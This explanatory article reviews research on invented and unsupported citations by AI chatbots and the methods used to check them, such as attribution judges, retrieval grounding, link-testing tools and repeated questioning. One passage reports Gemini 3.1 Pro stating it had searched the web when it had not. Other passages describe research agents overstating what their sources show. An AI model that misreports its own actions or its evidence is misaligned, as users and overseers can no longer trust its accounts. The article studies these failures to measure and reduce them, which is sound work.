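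People who check references by hand need a rule for doubtful cases. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes contacting several researchers about references the team marked as uncertain. The causes were often technical, including errors in reference-management software, and the team left those cases out of its results. It counted a reference as invented when the authors were real but no publication matched the title, journal and other details.

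A catalogue can show that a work exists and that a reference describes it correctly, but not that the work supports the claim. Harzing was able to open 12 of the most-cited articles that Web of Science listed as citing Van der Geer's imaginary article on writing. Eight of them cited it to support statements about unrelated subjects, such as semiconductors and blood pressure. If Van der Geer's article had existed, all eight references would have passed a bibliographic audit.

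## The attribution checker's view: read the source against the claim

In 2011, researchers published a count of how many focus groups other studies had held. The numbers ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5, and the researchers did not recommend any of them. Many later authors cited the paper as a recommendation. The researchers examined 205 articles that referred to their work and found this mistake in 50.7%. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of these citations, which cites the 2011 paper to justify holding three focus groups.

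A reference to a real source that doesn't support the claim would pass a bibliographic audit, but it misleads readers as much as an invented paper would and is harder to catch. Attribution checkers therefore open the source and compare it with the claim. This also exposes most invented references, because the checker finds no source to open.

The problem is much older than chatbots. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (2017) quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

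### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) proposes a standard for support. A statement (s) is *attributable to identified sources* if the system supplies passages (P) along with it and an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

In one of their examples, a chatbot says "he was 25 years old". A checker first has to write out what this means in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The cited passage gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out, so the claim passes.

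The standard deliberately leaves out whether the source is right. If the passage had wrongly given Harrison's birth year as 1945, a chatbot that gave his age as 23 would also have passed.

To score a whole answer, researchers use two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their cited sources support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a chatbot makes four claims about a city's trams:

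| Claim | Sources cited | What the sources show |
|---|---|---|
| The trams opened in 1901 | A, B | Both give 1901 |
| They closed in 1956 | C, D | C gives 1956; D only mentions trams |
| They carried 40 million people a year | E | E gives 14 million |
| They were Europe's fastest | None | – |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations (A, B and C) help support a claim, so precision is 60%. Deleting D and E would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 50%, so researchers need both measures.

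### From an answer to a verdict

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built an automatic checker for *HALLUHARD*, a test of how often models make unsupported claims in conversation. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims, each with its reference.
2. A second stage searches the web for the source. It reads five results at a time and stops when it has enough evidence, or after five rounds.
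3. The program downloads the full text, including PDFs, cuts it into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A model judges separately whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the content. If it can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web for itself.

One claim in the test was that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct in every detail, but the claim failed because the SimpleQA paper specifies that "reference answers should not change over time".

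An earlier checker, SAFE, reads only search engine snippets and could easily miss a sentence like that. Fetching the full text helps, but if the program leaves out the supporting passage in the third step, the judge will probably reject a correct claim.

### What HalluHard found

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three domains and checked up to five claims per answer. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checked them for software packages and functions that don't exist.

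Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest failure rate, at 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking had the lowest rate, at 53.8%. The Opus averages include programming, where search made no improvement. In the three domains with citations, Opus's rate was 71.5% without search and 30.6% with it.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two verdicts separately. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall failure rate gives the share of claims that had a correct reference but unsupported content:

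| Model | Faulty reference | Unsupported content | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

The last column contains the errors that a bibliographic audit would miss. Web search removed about four-fifths of the faulty references from both models. For GPT-5.2, however, the share of claims that had a correct reference but unsupported content hardly changed. This is probably the best evidence for the attribution checker's view, because it suggests that these errors can persist even as invented references become rare.

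Opus did much better with search, but it may have had easier sources to report. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT cited more research papers, many of which were PDFs the models couldn't open.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers in the same conversation.

To test the judge, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of reference verdicts and 92.5% of content verdicts. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of reference verdicts and 87.9% of content verdicts. It seems reliable on references and somewhat less so on content. With so few claims, though, the content figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The models in the test date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

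### Other audits of cited answers

Other audits have also found that real sources often don't support the claims that cite them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models by having them write research reports with web search. It checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

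More searching made the reports less accurate. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the decline to information overload.

Their counting method may exaggerate the problem, because their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If a model writes three sentences of its own analysis and then one sourced fact, the software may check all four against the source.

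*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) audited public search and research tools, including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Citation accuracy in the research tools ranged from 40% to 80%. The tools often gave one-sided answers to debatable questions.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the largest medical audit. They put 800 common medical questions to seven models and used a program called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. If unsupported statements were spread randomly, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but just over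 half of the responses were. The errors must therefore cluster in some responses, so a user who checks one statement learns something about the rest.

An unsupported claim can still be true, because the system may have read a good source and cited a different one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through research systems whose AI agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of those were hallucinations. In the rest, the text matched the agent's notes, but the agent had dropped a citation, cited too few sources or relied on a note that had no source.

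### Conclusions stronger than the sources

Hirsch and colleagues found that agents made few mistakes when they summarised one document at a time. When an AI-Q agent summarised everything a search had returned, 62.0% of its sentences contained an error. When an agent combines sources, ordinary attribution checking can also miss cases where some of the cited sources support a conclusion but others limit or contradict it.

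*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) calls this *smoothing*. One report in the study, on how AI systems can learn new tasks without losing old skills, concluded that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". But some of the evidence in the report's sources showed that freezing works.

To detect such cases, the researchers run two agents over every document a report cites. One collects evidence for the claim and the other looks for anything that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear side by side. A judge then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

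They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions and treated a score of 3 or more as material smoothing. It affected 25–27% of claims from GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research, depending on the question set. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator who scored a sample gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high.

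One likely cause is that the agents seldom read the pages they cite. On one set of 65 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was short snippets.

The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% of claims to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had much less effect.

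### How often human authors misreport their sources

Models should be compared with people, who also misreport what they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies of medical writing, covering about 32,000 citations, and estimates that 16.9% of citations misreport the source in some way. About half of these (8.0% of all citations) are major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all.

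In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, authors made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015) had put the total at 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. The newer analysis allows for authors citing the same reference several times, and when the researchers applied that method to the 28 older studies, the rate was 17.0%. They found no improvement since the 1980s, so the lower figure does not mean that authors have become more careful.

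The closest figures for models come from HalluHard's medical questions, where 29.2% of claims failed for Claude Opus 4.5 with search and 48.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. The models seem to do worse than published doctors, but the comparison is rough because HalluHard uses deliberately hard questions and also counts faulty references, while most of the human citations had been through peer review. Even so, the human rate is high enough that a misreported source is weak evidence that a model wrote the text.

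### When the judge is also a model

Critics of automatic attribution checking point out that it uses one language model to check another's output, and the checking model may misread sources too.

The judge has an easier task because it compares one claim with a given passage. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with a passage from the source, and asked them to label each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. The models separated correct from incorrect citations well. When they reasoned before answering, they scored 92 to 97 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

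That result is weaker evidence about difficult cases. In 431 of the 949 incorrect citations, the source contained nothing to support the claim, which was the easiest error to recognise. Only 25 involved claims that the source partly supported, and the models scored 19 to 43 at identifying these. The models also tended to judge claims as if wrong names or garbled terms had been corrected. A model that does this could approve a claim that names the wrong drug.

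People can check a judge's work by reading the passage it relied on, which is much quicker than finding the passage themselves. The two postgraduates who checked HalluHard's ten answers needed about ten hours, mainly because they had to understand the papers first.

### Sources behind a paywall

A checker can't compare a claim with a source it can't open. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic judge could not verify 2.74% of 6,852 citations that an earlier check had classed as real. In at least 23.9% of the unverified cases, it reported that a site had refused access.

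Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CiteTracer, propose a way around paywalls in *BIBAGENT*. Their program collects open-access papers that cite the closed source and extracts what each attributes to it. It groups matching statements and gives each group a weight (γ) based on how influential the papers are. Each group then votes (v) on the claim, with +1 for support, −1 for contradiction and 0 for neither:

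score = v₁γ₁ + v₂γ₂ + …

Suppose an article cites a closed trial as proof that a drug prevents strokes. Later papers with a combined weight of 0.7 report that the trial found no effect on strokes, and the rest, with a weight of 0.3, discuss only blood pressure. The score is −0.7, so the program reports a miscitation. It gives no verdict if the score is between −0.3 and 0.3 or if it has fewer than six papers.

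The team tested this on part of MisciteBench, a collection of 6,350 false citations that a model wrote about 254 real papers. The paywall test used the 3,810 simpler citations and hid the source. GPT-5 succeeded on 36.2% of them with ordinary web search and 80.3% with the new method.

The scoring was generous, since a program succeeded if any of three attempts gave the right verdict and explanation. If the attempts were independent, a program that was right 42% of the time would reach 80% (1 − 0.58³). Real attempts probably resemble one another, so the true single-attempt rate is likely higher than 42%. The test contained only false citations, so it doesn't measure how often the program would reject a correct one.

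A deeper weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method can reproduce a shared mistake. About half of the articles that cited the 2011 focus-group study misrepresented it in the same way, so a program that relied on those articles might well have concluded that the study recommended a specific number of focus groups. Obscure sources are also a problem, because few are cited by six open-access papers. MisciteBench avoids this problem by using highly cited articles from leading journals.

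### Partial support

Many claims are only partly supported by their source, so the failure rate depends on how a checker treats partial support. HalluHard's judge rejects these claims. Counting minor errors roughly doubles the human error rate in medicine, from 8.0% to 16.9%, and a strict rule may inflate the rates for models in a similar way.

Checkers also disagree about how much a reader may infer from a source. Rashkin and colleagues accept the claim about Harrison's age, which the reader has to work out by subtraction. The instructions Fan and colleagues publish for HalluHard's legal judge forbid inferring details the source doesn't state, so a judge that applied them literally could reject the same kind of claim.

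A graded scale records these differences better than a yes-or-no judgment, but people apply it less consistently. Two annotators who scored 73 claims on the five-point smoothing scale gave the same score to 58% of them and scores within one point of each other to 96%.

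## The retrieval view: let a model cite only what it has fetched

Audits and attribution checks begin after a model has written a text, and someone must repeat them for each new one. Retrieval grounding acts earlier, by limiting the model to documents fetched for the question. In the strictest version, a citation is a pointer to a document the system already holds, so the model cannot invent a source.

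Some early systems worked this way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* points out that they could not invent a web address, because they drew on a fixed collection or collected references only from pages they had opened. Today's chatbots search the open web, but many can also write an address or a reference themselves, so some of these are still invented.

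### From question to citation

Suppose a student asks a chatbot in which year a court decided an obscure case. A system with retrieval goes through roughly these steps:

1. The model decides whether to search, partly on the basis of its developer's instructions.
2. It turns the question into one or more short queries.
3. A search engine ranks documents by the words they share with the query, or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
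4. A program adds text from the best matches to the prompt.
5. The model writes its answer. Because the year is now in the prompt, the correct digits are far more probable than any others.
6. The program attaches a link or record it has stored, or the model writes the address or reference itself.

Retrieval can't help if the model doesn't search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. One product may therefore answer a question from fetched pages while another answers it from memory.

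A model's statement that it has searched isn't reliable evidence either. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, repeatedly told Gemini 3.1 Pro to search the web while it was writing prompts for them. It did not search, but its output typically stated that it had.

The last step matters most for invented sources. If the model writes only "document 3", a program can reject the pointer when there is no such document. If the model writes out a web address instead, it has to get every token right. As an illustration, if an address is 30 tokens long and the model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, it will get the whole address right only about 97% of the time (0.999³⁰). The model could therefore write an address that never existed, even with the right page in its prompt.

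### Copying a record or writing one

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, compared the two ways of finishing the job. The test used 104 papers from the computer-science bibliography DBLP and described each one loosely, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to produce the full reference. It worked with web search alone, with DBLP search while writing the reference itself, or with DBLP search and a program that copied the record. In the copying version, the model passed on only the record's key. The program fetched the entry and saved it to a file, so the model never handled the details. Averages over three runs were:

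| Result | Web search only | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, program copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", for example. It also made up page numbers when it couldn't find them. With access to DBLP, it made none of these errors, even when it wrote the reference itself. Copying mainly prevented omissions, because the model often left out the DOI, volume or pages when it wrote the reference. But the test used only about 300 references per version, so it could have missed wrong details in as many as 1% of references.

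Neither method did much to keep the model from choosing the wrong paper. Szeider blames the vague descriptions, since one like "Chaki ieee25" fits several papers in DBLP. A chatbot could ask the user which one they meant, but the test didn't allow questions. When the model guesses wrong, the program copies a flawless record of the wrong paper, which would pass a bibliographic audit. The test also used only papers that DBLP lists, so it doesn't show what happens with books, reports or news articles.

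In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) set an easier task with a wider range of papers. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models could search the web and had to return each reference in BibTeX, a format that typesetting software reads. They got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Missing details (10.1%) were much more common than invented ones (1.8%).

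Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models searched in 97.4% of cases, so the researchers conclude that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory.

That is plausible, but the companies' search tools don't show where each detail came from, and one of the study's checks suggests another cause. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Differences in memory can't easily explain the fall, because OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2024, before any of these papers appeared. The fall could have happened because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers.

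The researchers also built a tool, clibib, that fetches stored records from bibliographic databases. They gave each model its own draft and the fetched record, and told it to correct the draft. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, call the tool and write the reference in one process, they introduced errors into 4.8%.

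The 78.3% is probably optimistic, because the program appears to have looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the researchers' data. A user who knew only the title and first author would have neither.

### Web addresses that left no trace

Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch have run the largest test for invented web addresses, checking more than 220,000. They requested each page and, if it failed to load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. If they found a copy, they classed the address as a stale link; otherwise, they classed it as invented.

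Their main result, that 3–13% of addresses were invented, comes from a much smaller set of about 23,000 addresses, which ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in reports on up to 100 research questions. Most of the others, 168,021, came from three models answering questions written by experts. Of those, 8.2% failed to load, including stale links.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch also compared deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report, with ordinary models that can search. The agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, and the ordinary models invented 4.8%. But there were only two agents, and Google's supplied 11,309 of their 15,430 addresses. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is below the average for ordinary models. The agents' combined rate therefore reflects Google's product more than deep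 research in general. The researchers suspect that an agent may blend the patterns of several addresses it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's may be limited to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system.

They describe their rates as lower bounds, and some errors do make the rates too low. They did not count addresses where the site refused an automated request, and a few of those may be dead. An invented address can also seem real if the site answers every request with a working page, or if the archive once saved an error page for that address.

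Gaps in the archive have the opposite effect, because a real page that the archive never saved looks invented once it disappears. Suppose a model gives 1,000 addresses, including 20 that never existed and 50 for real pages that have since disappeared. If the archive saved 80% of those pages, the test would count the other ten as invented and report 30 invented addresses instead of 20. The paper acknowledges this overcount but still calls its rates lower bounds.

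Data from Amani and colleagues give some idea of its size. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and put the cited addresses through a similar test. DeepSeek's records attach citations only to pages that its search tool returned, so the model could not have made them up. Even so, the test labelled 132 of the 7,610 addresses (1.7%) as hallucinated. For ChatGPT, it labelled 2.0% of the addresses that search had returned as hallucinated, and only 1.0% of those that search had not returned.

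Most of these cases, which the researchers treat as hallucinations, are probably false alarms, although a search tool could occasionally return a bad address. A false-alarm rate of about 2% could explain much of the 3.0% that Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lowest rate in their test, but only a small part of the 13.3% for Google's agent. The comparison is rough because pages cited in older conversations have had longer to disappear.

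In everyday use, chatbots that search seem to invent few web addresses. ChatGPT cited 168,510 addresses in the donated conversations, and nearly 95% of them came from its search results. Most of the other 8,930 worked, and only 87 were labelled as hallucinated.

### Letting the model test its own links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch also offer a remedy, an 83-line program named urlhealth that a model can call while writing. It reports whether an address loads, is dead but archived, is dead with no archived copy, or gives an unclear response. Three models used it on 435 questions and could replace any address that failed. The share of addresses that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

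The paper's table of outcomes lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with a final rate below 1%. The table may include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. Another 10–20% of addresses gave an unclear response, usually because a site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or to a working site that restricted access.

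The model also has to act on what the tool reports. GPT-5 nano, a small model, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

The experiment measured only whether links loaded, so a model could do well by replacing a dead link with any live page, even one unrelated to the claim.

### Agents that invented no papers

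Romanov and colleagues published a more encouraging result in August 2026. They asked seven deep research agents to find up to 20 papers from before 2005 on how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps control the heartbeat. Each agent did the task five times, and the researchers checked every reference by hand. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral 3.5 and Edison, a specialised literature-search agent, invented no references.

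The other two agents invented many of the papers they cited. Of the 60 different papers that Qwen3.7-Plus cited, 27 did not exist, 31 were real but had errors in the reference, and two were entirely correct. GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Access to a deep research mode isn't enough by itself to prevent fabrication, though the study doesn't establish why these two agents failed.

This result is consistent with the earlier one about web addresses, because Romanov and colleagues checked whether papers existed, and an agent can name a real paper but give a bad address for it. Their models were also newer. The sample is small. Even Opus 4.8, which cited the most, gave only about 103 references over its five runs, many of them presumably repeats. Finding no invented papers among 103 references is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 3%. The study also covers a single topic, and the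 models may have learned some of these old papers in training.

An agent can avoid inventing papers and still give a poor account of the literature. The researchers built the task around 19 papers used in a 2006 review. Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of them on average and GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%, depending on the run. A reader who saw only a list of real papers could not tell how many relevant ones were missing.

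### Legal research tools

Retrieval should suit law well, because legal publishers already hold large, organised collections of cases and statutes. Some publishers have advertised it as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" in 2024.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that kind of claim on three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. Some were bar exam questions, some concerned law that varies by place or has recently changed, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. A fourth person regraded 48 of them and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

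They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower because it gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions. Close to half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

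These rates can't be compared with the shares of invented references in other studies, because most of the errors described involve real sources. In one example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool cited a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had decided. They think the search step chose it because the plaintiff's surname was Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times. The link worked and the case existed, so the citation was free of hallucination only by LexisNexis's narrow definition.

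Other answers got a case's legal status wrong. Lexis+ AI presented the California decision *Arturo D.* as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool stated that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. It also invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, even though it had fetched real documents.

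The causes of hallucination differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, while faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. A better search engine would therefore help Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw. The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version, so the rates probably don't describe the current products.

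### Answers about the news

Two large tests from 2025 looked at how AI tools cite journalism. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. Yet the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Grok 3 did particularly badly, with 154 of its 200 citations leading to error pages.

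The test checks only whether a cited article exists and is the right one, because the tool just has to find one known article and report its details. The results also show that a product sold as a search tool may still give web addresses that don't work. The test can't distinguish invented addresses from ones that once worked, because it didn't check an archive.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined whole answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so the 31% is not a rate of invented sources. Both tests used 2025 products, and the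 newer results from research agents suggest that some systems have improved since.

### What fetching settles

Retrieval comes closest to settling whether a cited source exists. When a program copies the link or record from the fetched material, the model has almost no opportunity to invent a source. When the model writes the link or reference itself after retrieval, the risk is lower than when it cites from memory, but varies widely between products. Users usually can't see which method a chatbot uses, but they can at least click a link to check whether it works.

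Copying a stored record keeps a reference's authors, title and date consistent with one another, but the record can still be for the wrong paper. About 15% of the references in Szeider's test had this problem, even with direct access to the database.

Attribution checking is still needed to establish whether a fetched source supports a claim, as GPT-5.2's results with web search in HalluHard showed. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, depending on the system. Some of the other claims had support in a different cited page, and some in pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. At least 15% had no support in anything the system had found. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, though on a sample of only 30.

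Retrieval does even less to establish standing, because a model can choose only from what its search engine returns. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube were among the most frequent sites in the search results for ChatGPT and Grok, but they never appeared in Claude's. An unreliable page, or one planted for a model to find, meets the retrieval requirement just as a court judgment does.

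## The model-signal view: look for the model's own signs of guessing

The methods so far all rely on something outside the model, such as a person, a catalogue or a fetched page. Another approach is to look for signs that the model was guessing. If training has made a paper's authors nearly certain, the model should name the same people each time it is asked, but if many names are about equally likely, its answers should vary.

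This approach appeals mainly because it needs no database. Catalogues cover consultancy reports, archival letters and book chapters badly, but anyone can ask a chatbot about one of these several times and compare the answers. Some signals also appear while the model is still writing, so a program could stop an invented name before a reader sees it.

### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, developed repeated questioning as a test for references. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, and counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact wording found nothing. By that rule, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles.

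The researchers then asked each model two kinds of question about its own titles. They asked directly whether the work exists, repeating the question ten times and recording the share of "yes" answers. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name who wrote the work in three separate sessions and then estimate how far the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model can easily say "yes" ten times to a plausible title, but it is less likely to invent the same names in all three sessions.

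One of their examples is "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly whether the paper existed, the model answered yes. When asked for the authors, it named Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another.

The researchers measured each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen invented title as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For GPT-4, the best direct question scored 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds of question gave the best results.

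Direct questions did much worse in *GhostCite*, where the models' verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. This may be partly because an AUC measures only ranking. A model that says "yes" to invented titles nine times out of ten and to real ones every time ranks them perfectly, but most of its individual answers about invented titles are wrong. A user who asks a chatbot once whether a paper exists therefore learns little.

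The indirect question fails when a title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The question also wrongly flags some real sources as fabricated, because a model may produce a real title but be unable to name who wrote it.

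Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and admit that an index of publications would be more accurate. Running all the questions on GPT-4 cost about $74, or seven cents per title, at 2023 prices. CiteAnchor, which looks up references, costs about a third of a cent. For ordinary journal articles, a lookup is clearly better.

### Agreement between runs and between models

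The same reasoning applies to asking for references more than once. Two models, or two runs of one model, should often agree on a real paper and seldom on an invented one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser compared the titles that ten models gave and found a large difference:

| Who named the title | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| Only one model | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
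| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| One model, in one of three runs | 28.6% |
| One model, in at least two of three runs | 88.9% |

A later breakdown in the paper gives 91.8% for three models, 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more. These figures are consistent with the 95.6% if the first two are for exactly three and exactly four models.

Naser describes the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% as a 5.8-fold improvement, but the baseline is unusually low. It counts each distinct title once and includes only titles named by a single model, so it leaves out the well-known papers that several models cite. Of all 69,557 references in the data, 58.3% matched a real work. Compared with trusting every reference a model gives, the improvement is closer to 1.6-fold.

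The lists of real papers in some of Naser's prompts may also have inflated the agreement. Models that choose five papers from the same list will often choose the same ones, all of them real. The full data set evidently includes these choices, because models invented only 41.7% of references overall, but 74.1% when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for influential work. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which probably took most of their references from the lists, shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15–25% for most pairs of models. If the agreement figures include choices from the lists, agreement between models citing from memory is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

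Filtering by agreement also discards some real works. About one in six of the titles that only one model named was real. These real titles are probably the less famous works, which a researcher may most need help finding.

### Judging the reference by its wording

Naser also trained a program to judge a reference from its text alone, using 27 features such as the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and whether there is a DOI. The best version used many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and reached an AUC of 0.876. When Naser trained it on nine models and tested it on the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834 across the ten tests, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

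The references labelled as invented listed fewer authors than the real ones, an average of 1.81 compared with 2.07. Only 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. That makes sense if models recall first authors better than co-authors. No feature is a strong predictor alone. The best was the year, with an AUC of 0.619.

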